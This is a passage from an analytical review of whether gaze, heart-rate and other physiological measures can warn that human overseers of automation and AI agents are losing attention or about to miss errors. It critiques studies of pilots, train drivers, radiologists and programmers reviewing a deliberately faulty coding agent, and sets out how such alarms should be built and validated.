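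Sarmento, Rehder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison Between Baseline and Recovery ECG Data in an Experiment*, made five-minute resting ECG recordings of 24 volunteers before and after two simulated combat flights. Three recordings were too noisy to use. Heart rate was significantly lower after the flights in 11 of the 21 people analysed, significantly higher in nine and not significantly different in one. These results are heart rates, although the abstract reports significant changes in HRV. The comparison includes no data from during the flights.

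Even those counts make the change look larger than it was. The team averaged heart rate over 30-second windows that started every five seconds, so each window shared 25 seconds of heartbeats with the next, but they tested the windows as if they were independent. Almost any slow drift would look statistically significant in such a test. More usefully, Sarmento and colleagues found that readings were steadier after the flights and recommend using those as the resting baseline, since people may be excited or nervous beforehand. An overseer's first reading of the day could mislead for the same reason. But a reading taken after a watch may include the fatigue that the baseline is meant to help detect.

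Eye tracking has a larger literature. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that eye tracking can make drone operations safer and more efficient. Most of the results it summarises concern mental load, and they differ on which measure to use. In an experiment with 19 military student pilots and flight officers, pupils widened under high load, but the length of fixations and the spread of gaze stayed about the same. In another experiment, with 20 people, a computer model classified workload minute by minute with 78% accuracy, using reaction time as well as pupil size and the spread and regularity of gaze.

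Two smaller studies in the review are relevant to setting an alarm. In one, a licensed pilot flew repeated circuits of an airfield. Eye measures distinguished some phases of flight, while HRV changed mainly with the number of circuits already flown, much as SDNN followed task order in Duval and colleagues' study. In the other, ten students controlling simulated drones moved their eyes between panels in five distinct patterns, and the four best performers each used a different one. An alarm that compared everyone with a single model of good scanning would have flagged some of the best operators.

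Only a few of the studies resemble an overseer's job. Foroughi and colleagues asked 96 students to monitor three automated sensor feeds that differed in reliability. Students were about 2.5 times as likely to overlook an error when the automation missed a target as when it raised a false alarm. They divided their viewing time about equally among the three feeds, however reliable each one was, so a supervisor looking only at the gaze record would have thought they were monitoring diligently. An overseer of a software agent who looks everywhere may still find it harder to catch a problem the agent fails to mention than to recognize a needless warning.

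Roy and colleagues came closest to testing bodily signals over a long drone mission. As time passed, their five volunteers blinked more and made fewer fixations. Slower responses went with fewer fixations and a lower ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in heart rate. Russo and colleagues present these measures as effective markers of engagement. They may be, but five people are too few to show this reliably, and response times, blinks and fixations could each have drifted independently as the session went on, as pupil size and errors did in the city-and-mountain experiment by van den Brink and colleagues.

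Boredom is probably the more relevant condition for oversight. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours, with action needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up, who scored only 1% lower, was distracted for almost a third of it and kept switching back to check. An alarm that sounded whenever the eyes left the screen would have interrupted this person constantly and prevented very little. In an approval queue, whether the overseer's attention returns in time matters much more than whether it wanders.

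### Train drivers after an hour of mental work

Modern trains increasingly control their own speed while a driver watches, so train drivers are becoming overseers too. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and another six on a real train, on a track closed to other traffic. Each drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a memory task and drove for another 15 minutes. For the memory task, they listened to a series of numbers and typed either the latest number or one from up to three places back, depending on the difficulty.

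While driving, the drivers sounded the horn whenever they saw one of eight large orange targets beside the track. In the simulator, they also had to keep operating a dead man's handle, a safety device that checks that the driver is still responsive. The team expected fatigue to raise HRV, slow breathing, lengthen blinks and make responses worse. The table shows how far each bodily measure was from the driver's own average, in units of that driver's standard deviation.

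| | Simulator, first and second drive | Real train, first and second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Rated sleepiness, from 1 to 9 | 3.2, then 5.5 | 2.2, then 3.3 |
| HRV (RMSSD) | −0.35, then 0.32 | −0.31, then 0.32 |
| Breathing rate | 0.09, then −0.08 | 0.13, then −0.11 |
| Blink duration | −0.44, then −0.44 | −0.70, then −0.70 |
| Time to sound the horn | 4.5 s, then 3.7 s | 11.7 s, then 3.5 s |
| Missed responses on the handle | 0.47, then 0.43 | not recorded |

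HRV and breathing changed in the expected direction in both settings, while blink duration stayed the same. The drivers felt sleepier, but they reacted faster and missed about as many responses on the handle. None of the differences was statistically significant. On the real train, only five drivers had usable HRV data, too few for the team's test to reach significance. Even if all five change in the same direction, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625. In the simulator, ten drivers had usable HRV data, which was enough for the test to reach significance.

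Bosch and colleagues nevertheless regard HRV and breathing as the most promising signals for monitoring drivers, partly because the two measures, which they treat as independent, agreed in two settings. The agreement is some support, but the measures aren't independent, since the heart speeds up and slows down with each breath. There was also no comparison group that rested for the hour. In the doorkeeper experiment by Matuz and colleagues, some HRV measures rose even in students who watched documentaries. The drivers had sat for more than an hour between the start of the first drive and the second, and some may have been nervous at first. Sitting that long or calming down could raise HRV without any mental fatigue.

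The memory task also induced the less relevant kind of fatigue. The researchers point out that the task tires people through sustained effort, while a driver watching an automated train tires from having too little to do.

Equipment failed often, mainly on the real train, where vibration broke connections and several wireless sensors competed for bandwidth. Blink data remained for nine of the 14 simulator drivers and three of the six on the real train. The drivers rated the eye-tracking glasses the least comfortable sensor, at 3.6 out of 5, against 4.2 for the breathing belt. An overseer at a desk wouldn't face vibration and could use a tracker mounted below the screen instead of glasses, so neither problem should matter much for gaze tracking in an office.

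### A bodily change without a loss of performance

A warning is useful only if errors are more likely when it sounds than when it doesn't. If the trains had carried an alarm that sounded whenever a driver's HRV rose above their own average, it would have sounded mostly during the second drive, when drivers responded faster and missed no more than before. Those would have been false alarms by the study's only measures of performance.

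Bosch and colleagues instead argue that practised drivers can keep responding correctly out of habit while their state gets worse, so that bodily signals show a problem that performance hides. This is plausible because the drivers had learned what the orange targets looked like, which would speed up their responses and could hide a real decline. Tired people can also compensate by trying harder, and might then have little capacity left to deal with something unexpected.

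But this argument can explain any result, because if performance falls when HRV rises, the signal appears to work, and if performance holds up, the signal appears to have detected the problem early. To tell an early warning from an irrelevant change, researchers have to continue the test until some people fail, then check whether the signal changed more beforehand in those people than in the rest. The test events also need to be easy enough to miss. Drivers watching for eight bright orange panels have an easier task than an overseer who has to notice that one plausible-looking command deletes the wrong folder.

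### Supervising an autopilot

*Physiological Markers of Vigilance Variation in a Supervisory Task* (Maille, Salomone and colleagues, 2022) used a task better suited to this purpose. Researchers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the aircraft maker Airbus were looking for signals to use in cockpit simulators. They first gave eight people a 30-minute version of the psychomotor vigilance task, the reaction-time test for sleepiness. Nine others then supervised an autopilot for 48 minutes. They entered new values for heading, speed and altitude, checked that the aircraft followed them, and touched the screen when one of 16 alarms appeared.

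In the reaction-time test, SDNN and PERCLOS (the share of time the eyes are mostly closed) both rose over the session. Average reaction times didn't slow significantly, but including either measure improved predictions of how quickly people responded. Blink rate didn't help. These results link bodily signals to performance, but the test measured quick reactions to an obvious signal rather than detection of a subtle error. Alpha-band brain activity, which tends to increase with drowsiness, was also linked to slower reactions. The correlation of 0.07 was statistically significant but accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation.

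SDNN and PERCLOS rose again while the nine participants supervised the autopilot, and participants felt more tired at the end. Maille and colleagues conclude that the measures are sensitive to vigilance whatever the task, but acknowledge that they had difficulty relating performance on the autopilot task to the loss of vigilance. Time alone could explain why both signals and tiredness increased.

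SDNN was higher in the busy parts of the session, when alarms came at least twice as fast as in the other parts, and this doesn't fit either.

This result is the opposite of the usual rule that load lowers HRV. The busy parts may still have been easy, or reaching for the screen may have disturbed the heartbeat. Either way, a designer who applied the load rule from drone studies to this task would have misread the signal.

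### Air traffic controllers and the clock

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) used brain waves rather than gaze or heart rate, but how the team validated their measure matters for any sensor. They first gave 13 students a ten-minute reaction-time test twice. Reactions were slower in the ninth minute than in the first, so the team labelled the first minute "high vigilance" and the ninth "low vigilance", and trained a program to distinguish the two using recordings from scalp electrodes. The resulting index correlated modestly with reaction times (−0.24).

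They then tested the method on ten professional air traffic controllers, who supervised highly automated traffic in a simulation based on real flights at Munich. The researchers retrained the program on a 15-minute session, this time labelling the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. During the first five minutes, they also asked the controllers two questions about the traffic to keep them alert. In later 45-minute sessions, the index fell over time, and the program distinguished high from low vigilance with up to 84% accuracy.

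The data were labelled early or late by time alone, so a program that knew only the time could have scored 100%. Anything that changes steadily during a session could also help the program, including electrodes drying out and controllers settling into their chairs. The student experiment's team wrote that only behavioural data could confirm that the brain changes reflected a real loss of vigilance. For the controllers, Sebastiani and colleagues don't report reaction times or whether any conflicts between aircraft were missed. The 84% therefore measures how well brain waves separate early from late in a session, and nobody can convert it into a number of errors caught.

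The same question applies to any product advertised as accurately detecting low vigilance from gaze or HRV. If the developers labeled their data by time on task, a fair test would compare the product with a timer.

### What carries over from active control to monitoring

Of these results, the method for recording what people look at transfers best to overseeing AI. Duval and colleagues solved a harder version of the problem than an approval queue presents, because the software that displays a command already has each word's position on the screen. Gaze can be recorded whether a person is flying, driving or waiting, so the method can also show whether an overseer looked at the path in a delete command. But such a record can't rule out a miss, since balanced looking across the sensor feeds didn't prevent misses in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment.

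The findings on load apply to busy oversight posts. Someone running four agents that are all waiting for an answer is in much the same position as a participant who has to follow a second motorcycle. In steady light, wider pupils, shorter blinks and lower HRV could together suggest that the person has too much to do, if the system averages the signals over many minutes and compares each person with their own baseline. But the drone studies link these signals to harder conditions rather than to particular mistakes.

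An alarm built on these same findings could do harm at a quiet post, because it would not go off when an overseer stopped paying attention. Data from the train drivers and the autopilot supervisors give some support for an alarm that responds to rising HRV instead. But in both groups HRV rose with time on the job, and neither study tied the rise to missed events in the supervisory task.

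## Tests on people checking the work of AI

An overseer of AI mostly judges work that looks finished, which pilots and train drivers rarely have to do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *Looks Fine to Me*. They recorded gaze, pulse, breathing and typing while 36 people used a coding agent that was sometimes wrong, and the researchers knew which mistakes each person let through.

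### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python programming skill as intermediate. In each of six tasks, they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. They could read or edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass some automatic checks before they could move on, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

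Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, failed the checks on another, and had a silent defect on the third, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The order varied between participants, and everyone saw their results after the first round.

In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, and nine of 12 people fixed the defect. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times, but it wrote "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so its code also merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 people fixed that defect.

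Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (an average of 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round), so asking whether they were sure would have revealed very little about whether they had missed a defect.

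Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person got:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't realise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

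In 37 of the 43 misses, then, the person did more checking than the task required.

### Gaze, pulse and time

Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and an optical pulse signal, along with a sports watch.

| | Defect fixed | Defect missed | Same person's catch and miss compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | 7 more in the catch |
| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 | no significant difference |
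| Average saccade size | 7.1° | 8.4° | no significant difference |
| Minutes on the task | 10.8 | 5.8 | not reported separately |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% | not reported separately |

The first two columns suggest that people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less, as if they were reading closely. But these columns also compare different people. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and the totals imply that six caught every one they saw and 14 caught none. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and beginners 17%, so skill explains some of this. Skilled programmers may also read code differently, whatever their state.

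A warning has to distinguish when a person is about to miss an error from when the same person would catch one, so the 16 people with one catch and one miss provide the fairer test. Among them, the differences in saccades were no longer significant, and the difference in fixations reversed. These people fixated more often when they caught the defect, but an alarm based on the pooled data would have treated frequent fixations as a sign of a miss. After the researchers adjusted for time on task, round and order, the link between fixations and catching a defect was too uncertain to support an alarm in either direction.

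The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. The watch produced usable data, but none of its heart or breathing measures reliably distinguished defects people caught from those they missed, or correct code from faulty code. The measures showed that bodily arousal declined gradually over the session, probably because people were settling in. Meanwhile, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, so an alarm for falling arousal would probably have sounded more often as people improved.

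Time on task separated fixes from misses much more clearly. Participants spent almost twice as long on a task when they fixed the silent defect, and more of that time not typing. How fast they typed and how far they moved the cursor made no difference. These results may not be enough to conclude that people who take their time catch more errors, or that a system should question quick approvals.

However, catching the defect must have added some of the extra time. The clock ran until the participant moved on, so it included explaining the problem to the agent, waiting for new code and testing it again. Waiting presumably also counted as time without typing. If repairs took up all five extra minutes, catches and misses would have looked the same until the moment of discovery, and timing would have given no warning of a miss. The total times in the paper can't show whether this happened. A better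 comparison would stop the clock when the participant first recognised the defect.

Tasks also differed in ways that a simple time limit would not account for. People spent longer on the class times task (8.7 minutes), which only one of them got right, than on the refunds task (6.1 minutes).

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked distinguished catches from misses better than their confidence did. The 16 people with one catch and one miss rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. These ratings have the same weakness as the time measure, because finding a defect could make people feel they had been more thorough.

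The task just before a silent defect may also have affected whether participants fixed it. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short while, but only six people had a correct task between the failure and the defect. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

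### Which limits could hide a real effect

The small sample could hide a modest effect of gaze or heart activity, but probably not a strong one. With 28 catches and 43 misses, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Time without typing differed by 1.29 standard deviations between catches and misses, so it was easy to detect. A gaze or heart measure with a difference just under 0.7 could have gone unnoticed, but it wouldn't have been much use for judging single tasks. Someone using it to tell a random miss from a random catch would be right only about 70% of the time.

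This reasoning assumes that the sensors measured the right signals at the right time, and they may not have. The watch measured pulse optically at the wrist, which works poorly when the wearer is typing. The analysis also averaged each signal over a whole task, so a ten-second lapse would be lost among several minutes of normal readings. When people caught an error, the average included the time they spent fixing it. These problems could hide even a strong effect, and Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that whole-task summaries may obscure brief changes.

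People also had little chance to lose attention during the session. A new task came every few minutes, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four out of six tasks, and people did better in the second round than in the first. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether eye or heart measures can detect an overseer losing attention in the third hour of uneventful monitoring.

The kind of defect probably explains the null result rather than hiding an effect. People had to think of cases such as back-to-back classes or a refund equal to the charge, and a rested person with a steady pulse can fail to do that. A better pulse sensor probably wouldn't show that someone is testing the wrong thing. I expect that a larger study with better equipment would find little more in the heart data for silent defects like these.

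Gaze tracking could provide more information than has been reported. The reported measures describe how the eyes moved, but not whether the person looked at the faulty line or the requirement it broke.

### Where reviewers look in code

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, cite an earlier code-review experiment in which the time people spent looking at buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found. Their own experiment tested whether people look differently at code they believe an AI wrote. Thirty-two software professionals reviewed four short Python files in front of a desk-mounted eye tracker. Humans had written all the code, but comments in two of the files marked some passages as AI-generated. Each of these passages carried the label for some reviewers and not for others.

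Reviewers looked longer at the labelled passages. The label added about five seconds to the 15 they spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference to the time they spent on very short or simple passages. Saccades stayed the same length, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

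That conclusion is doubtful. Saccade length helps to distinguish reading from skimming, but someone who reads the same lines twice checks more without changing the length of their saccades. The label also displayed the instruction the AI had supposedly received, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it to understand or check the code. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from using the instruction rather than from distrust.

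The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so the extra seconds may or may not have helped. A label changed viewing time for identical code by up to 60%, so a personal baseline recorded during reviews of human-written code might not suit reviews of AI-written code.

### Predicting disagreement with AI captions

In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tried to infer whether people agreed with an AI's output before those people gave their answer. Thirty people looked at 154 photographs with captions that they believed a machine had written. Half the captions contained one wrong word, such as "orange" for a banana. Participants clicked to agree or disagree, taking slightly less than five seconds on average. Meanwhile, a tracker recorded their gaze and pupils, and a camera filmed their faces.

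The researchers then trained computer models to predict whether each answer was an agreement or a disagreement. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of agreements and the percentage of disagreements it predicts correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| Data and method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Face only, tested on new people | 50% |
| Face, gaze and pupils, tested on new people | 52% |
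| Gaze and pupils, tested on new people | 57% |
| Gaze and pupils, a model for each person, same settings for all | about 62% |
| Gaze and pupils, a model for each person, best settings for each | 68% |

The 68% is too optimistic. For each person, the researchers tried nine combinations of eye measures and time windows and kept the one that scored best. With about 136 usable answers per person, luck could make the best of nine equally good combinations look several points better than the rest. The researchers also ran a statistical test showing that everyone's best combination beat their second best, but that is true by definition. The 62% is more believable, although the researchers had also used the full data to choose which eye measures to include.

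Even a perfect version of this model would not warn that an overseer is about to miss an error, because it predicts what the viewer thinks of the caption. Someone who overlooks the wrong word agrees with the caption, so the model would correctly predict "agree" and raise no alarm. It might help with the different problem of an overseer who has doubts but approves anyway.

Mohamed Selim and colleagues have published their processed recordings, which could still support a more relevant test. Participants misjudged about 11% of captions on average, so some accepted captions with a wrong word. Anyone could check whether participants' eyes behaved differently on those captions than on correct ones. In Martin and colleagues' experiment with turning patches, pupils seemed to widen after some events that people failed to report. If the same happened with captions, it would be evidence that the eyes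 can reveal an error the person has missed.

### Radiologists reading with AI

Eye-tracking studies of people checking AI output have tested radiologists more often than programmers, and radiologists' misses are easier to score. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced breast-screening readers judged 60 mammograms, then judged them again six weeks later with an AI system marking suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

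The readers' gaze hardly changed. In the cases where the AI missed the cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 to 34 seconds, so this is a difference of about one fixation per case. A monitor would have had to pick up that difference to detect a failure that nearly halved the readers' performance. The count must use a strict definition of a fixation, because in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, people reading dental X-rays made about 2.2 per second with or without AI.

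Some of that fall may have occurred because readers required stronger evidence in the second round, when everyone used the AI. In that round, they also raised fewer false alarms on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the researchers saw gaze change only when the AI was wrong. The changes averaged only about 6% in the rate of fixations and 4% in their length, so gaze may not be a useful sign of AI errors. Accounts also disagree about the shorter fixations, which Taib and colleagues link to the AI's false alarms and AuntMinnie links to the cancers it missed.

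Coverage, the share of the image a person looks at, seems a more promising measure, but two studies found that it changed in opposite directions when AI improved performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better, even though their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They spent an extra second on the lesion and less time on the rest of the breast. An alarm triggered by falling coverage would therefore have gone off when their performance had improved.

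In Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues' *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes that supposedly came from an AI and later without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they looked at about ten percentage points more of the lungs, took 4.9 seconds longer and were more accurate.

One of the three radiologists shows why coverage is hard to interpret even for a single person. Without boxes, this radiologist looked at the smallest share of the lungs but found the most lesions. With boxes, this radiologist's coverage rose slightly, but the number of correct readings fell from eight to two in the 12 cases where a lesion had no box and nothing else was marked. The other two radiologists did slightly better on those cases with boxes. Twelve cases is a small sample. The coverage figures also come from cases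 with correct boxes, so they don't show where this radiologist looked during the misses.

When Matsumoto and colleagues compared gaze with and without boxes, they had to discard about a fifth of the correctly marked cases for two of the radiologists, because the tracker had captured the radiologist's gaze less than half the time in at least one reading. A live warning system would have had little gaze data to use in those cases.

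Older research suggests how often a perfect gaze record would have helped. *Spatial and time domain analysis of eye-tracking data during screening* summarises work by Kundel and colleagues, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung cancer. In 30% of the errors, the radiologist never fixated on the cancer. In another 25%, they fixated on it without recognising it, and in the remaining 45% they looked at it and decided it was harmless.

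## Turning the signals into a warning and testing it

Kundel's radiologists had already made their errors before anyone examined their gaze records. A warning has to come before a miss, or at least before the miss does harm, and its builders have to show that it does. Building and testing one follows a fixed order: choose the event to predict, collect labelled examples, record each overseer's normal readings, cut the data into windows, train a model, set the alarm threshold, and test the result on new people and later days. Mistakes are common at every step, and several published models with accuracies above 80% have at least one serious fault.

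### Choosing the event to predict

A product that "detects failing attention" might detect a lapse as it happens, predict the next missed error, or track a slow decline over a shift. These tasks need different data and give different lead times.

| Job | Data needed | Lead time | What it has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a current lapse | the last few seconds | none, unless software can hold the action | a log of response times |
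| Predict the next miss | seconds or minutes that end before the error appears | about a second in the best laboratory test | the usual miss rate for items of that kind |
| Track a slow decline | several minutes at a time | minutes or more, but with no indication of which item is at risk | a timer |

The lead time a warning needs depends on the overseer's job. An approval queue needs almost none, because the software can hold an approval after the reviewer clicks, but the safety operator in a robotaxi needs time to look up and act. *Developing an EEG-based on-line closed-loop lapse detection and mitigation system* describes driving experiments in which the alarm gave no lead time, because it sounded only after the driver had failed to respond to the car leaving its lane.

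Researchers often predict something easier to measure than missed errors, such as response times. Prendez tested 23 hospital staff, mostly resident physicians, in 38 sessions, some of them after less than five hours' sleep. In one task they pressed a key when a red dot appeared, and in the other they decided whether each heart trace showed signs of a heart attack. The study's models predict how fast people answered, with a typical error of 17 to 31 milliseconds for the dots and about a second for the traces. But someone may answer slowly on a heart trace because they are being careful. The software also recorded whether each decision was right, so the data could have shown what people's eyes and hearts were doing before they missed a heart attack.

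The dissertation also gives a rare measure of what sensors add. In an early analysis of 24 sessions, a model that used only sleep, anxiety and room temperature had a typical error of 22.5 milliseconds. Adding data from a wristband and an eye tracker reduced the error to 20.4 milliseconds, but this gain was much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

### Getting labels from seeded errors or probes

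A model learns from examples of errors labelled as caught or missed. Real AI errors are a poor source because they are rare and nobody may discover the ones the overseer missed. The alternative is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, which the software intercepts before they can do damage.

These labels accumulate slowly. Suppose an overseer handles 300 requests in a watch, one in 50 is a seeded error, and the overseer misses 20% of the seeded errors. At six seeded errors a watch, collecting 50 misses takes about 42 watches, or two months of working days. Planting more errors would speed this up but change the job, since people catch a larger share of targets when targets are common. The difficulty of the seeded errors also matters. If only an inattentive person could miss them, attention will explain nearly every miss, and the warning will look far more useful than it would be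 against subtle errors.

Probes give labels faster. A probe is a small extra task, such as pressing a key when a symbol appears, and a slow or absent response marks a lapse. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* built reaction-time probes into a simulated multitasking job. It also proposes doing the same on trains by recording how quickly drivers answer the vigilance alarms they already get. Nobody has yet validated this method in real work.

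What the model learns depends on the choice of probe. *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance* compared two tests in sleep-deprived people. The standard psychomotor vigilance task recorded lapses on 10% of trials, fewer than half of them with open eyes. A newer test recorded lapses on 33% of trials, about two thirds of them with open eyes. A model trained on the standard test would learn mostly to recognise closed eyelids rather than inattention with open eyes.

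The worst labels are based on time elapsed in the session, like those Sebastiani and colleagues used for air traffic controllers. A score trained on them will show the overseer getting worse during every session, even when the overseer catches every error.

### Recording a personal baseline

Because resting HRV differs so much between people, the alarm needs a personal baseline. The baseline readings should come from ordinary reviewing while the overseer is catching seeded errors, not from rest. They should cover several days and different times of day, or the system may classify a normal change between morning and afternoon as a decline.

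A less obvious mistake is to calculate the baseline from data that a live system would not yet have. The researchers who tested train drivers expressed each reading relative to the driver's own average over both drives. That is reasonable in an analysis after the event, but an alarm running during the first drive would have no data from the second. Researchers can test for this mistake by recalculating every baseline from earlier data alone and checking whether accuracy drops.

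### Ending the window before the error

The length of a window, the stretch of data used for a single judgment, has to suit the event being detected. *Automatic Detection of Microsleep Episodes With Deep Learning* (Malafeev, Hertig-Godeschalk and colleagues, 2021) defines microsleeps as fragments of sleep shorter than 15 seconds, so at least half of a 30-second window containing one is waking data. Longer windows also delay the alarm. Two and a half minutes after an abrupt change in an overseer's state, half of the data in a five-minute HRV window still comes from before the change.

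The end of the window matters even more, because if the window includes the error or the response to it, the model may detect the failure instead of predicting it. *ID3RSNet*, a model for detecting drowsy drivers, avoids this problem. In its data, 27 people drove a simulated car at night for 90 minutes and steered back whenever it drifted out of lane. The model received only the three seconds of brain activity before each drift, so it could not have picked up the driver's reaction.

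Prendez's driving study shows how easily a predictive model can include information that comes too late for a warning. Thirty-six people sat in a simulated self-driving car, took part in a video meeting on a tablet, and had to take over at roadworks. The final model predicted their response time from nine variables, including the hardest braking and sharpest steering during the takeover and a workload rating that people gave after the drive. These three variables may help to explain a slow response, but they were not available in time to warn of one. The gaze variable was available in time, and people who had looked at the tablet for longer beforehand responded more slowly.

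The fault is more serious in the eye-tracking model with 87% accuracy. In *Visualizing Eye-Tracking Dynamics for Predicting Human Error in Virtual Reality*, Ghahremani, Niknam and colleagues (2026) recorded one person doing two-digit multiplication in a headset, in 300 ten-minute sessions over 18 months. She had up to 15 seconds for each problem and pressed a button when she had an answer. She answered 15,217 problems correctly and 1,026 wrongly, and ran out of time on 1,100. The models used data on her eyelids, pupils and gaze direction from the last quarter of a second of each attempt.

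The 87% is for distinguishing unanswered problems from correctly answered ones. The last quarter of a second comes just before the participant pressed the button for a correct answer, but just before time ran out for an unanswered problem. The model could therefore succeed by recognising that someone is about to respond, and checking whether 14.75 seconds had passed would have identified the unanswered problems just as well. The lead time is at most a quarter of a second.

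Her wrong answers are a closer match for an overseer approving a bad command, but the models failed to detect them reliably. When the models had to distinguish all three outcomes, the model with the best overall accuracy recognised only 10% of the wrong answers. Many of her wrong answers were slips, such as 468 for 668, which she seems to have given with full confidence. Ghahremani and colleagues suggest that this confidence made her eyes behave much as they did when she was right.

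In *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025) classified errors after the fact. Nine commercial pilots worked on a tablet in a small aircraft while someone else flew it, at times in spirals at twice normal gravity. The pilots tracked convoys from radio messages, classified targets on the ground and acknowledged warnings within five seconds. Models sorted one-second windows of physiological signals into errors and non-errors. The researchers chose that length partly to capture the brain's response in the half second after a mistake.

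In flight, accuracy was 88% with brain waves and 82.5% with eye tracking, though only four pilots had usable eye data because the others needed prescription glasses. These signals might still help in an approval queue, where software could hold a command for a second after the click. But a person presumably has to register a mistake in some way before their body reacts to it, and it is doubtful that they do when they approve a command without noticing anything wrong.

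The heart signal did no better than guessing, at 51.5%. McGuire and Moshfeghi suspect that the physical demands of flight masked it, but their near-chance result also covers the trials on the ground. A simpler explanation is that a one-second window contains only one or two heartbeats. They also tried windows of five to ten seconds, but these are still very short for HRV. The result rules out HRV as a detector of single errors, at least in this form, but provides little evidence about whether it can track a decline over many minutes.

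A builder can check for this kind of leak by repeating the analysis with windows that end one, five and 30 seconds before the error. If accuracy drops sharply as soon as the window ends earlier, the model was detecting the failure or its aftermath.

### Predicting a miss a second ahead

The clearest forecast of individual misses came from *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), a laboratory study that recorded the brain's magnetic fields. In it, 21 students watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. The dots normally turned aside, but when one failed to turn, the student had about 0.4 seconds to press a button and prevent a collision. In one half-hour condition, only 6% of the relevant dots failed to turn, and the share of these that students missed rose from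 40% in the first block to 76% in the last. These figures are rough because each block held only two such dots per student.

For each student, the researchers trained a set of classifiers, using only trials the student had handled correctly, to estimate from the brain recording how far a dot was from the object. The classifiers were less accurate on trials that ended in a miss, as if the student's brain had been following the dot less closely. The researchers predicted a miss whenever the classifiers' running score fell below a threshold taken from the other 20 students.

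The prediction was right 59% of the time when the dot had been visible for just 80 milliseconds, 1.16 seconds before it reached the turning point. Accuracy was about 64% with 0.8 seconds to go and peaked at 65.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite three earlier brain-recording studies that did 8 to 13 percentage points better than chance, so a gain of 15 points was good by the field's standards. They also cite a 2009 study by O'Connell and colleagues that reported warning signs in brain waves up to 20 seconds before errors, although finding a trend averaged over many errors is much easier than predicting a single error.

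The design is worth copying because it trains only on correct work, and an overseer produces thousands of correct decisions but few known misses. The data ended before anyone could tell whether the dot would turn, so they don't include the response. The researchers found no sign that the method's performance differed between early and late in the session, so elapsed time probably doesn't explain its success.

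The equipment can't leave the laboratory because it needs a helmet of 160 sensors in a magnetically shielded room. The study offers little evidence that gaze could replace it. The researchers also tracked the students' eyes, and on correctly handled trials they found no good evidence that blinks or saccades changed as the decrement set in. But they didn't try to predict misses from the eye data, so it remains unclear whether gaze could warn of them.

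### Training a model that doesn't just tell the time

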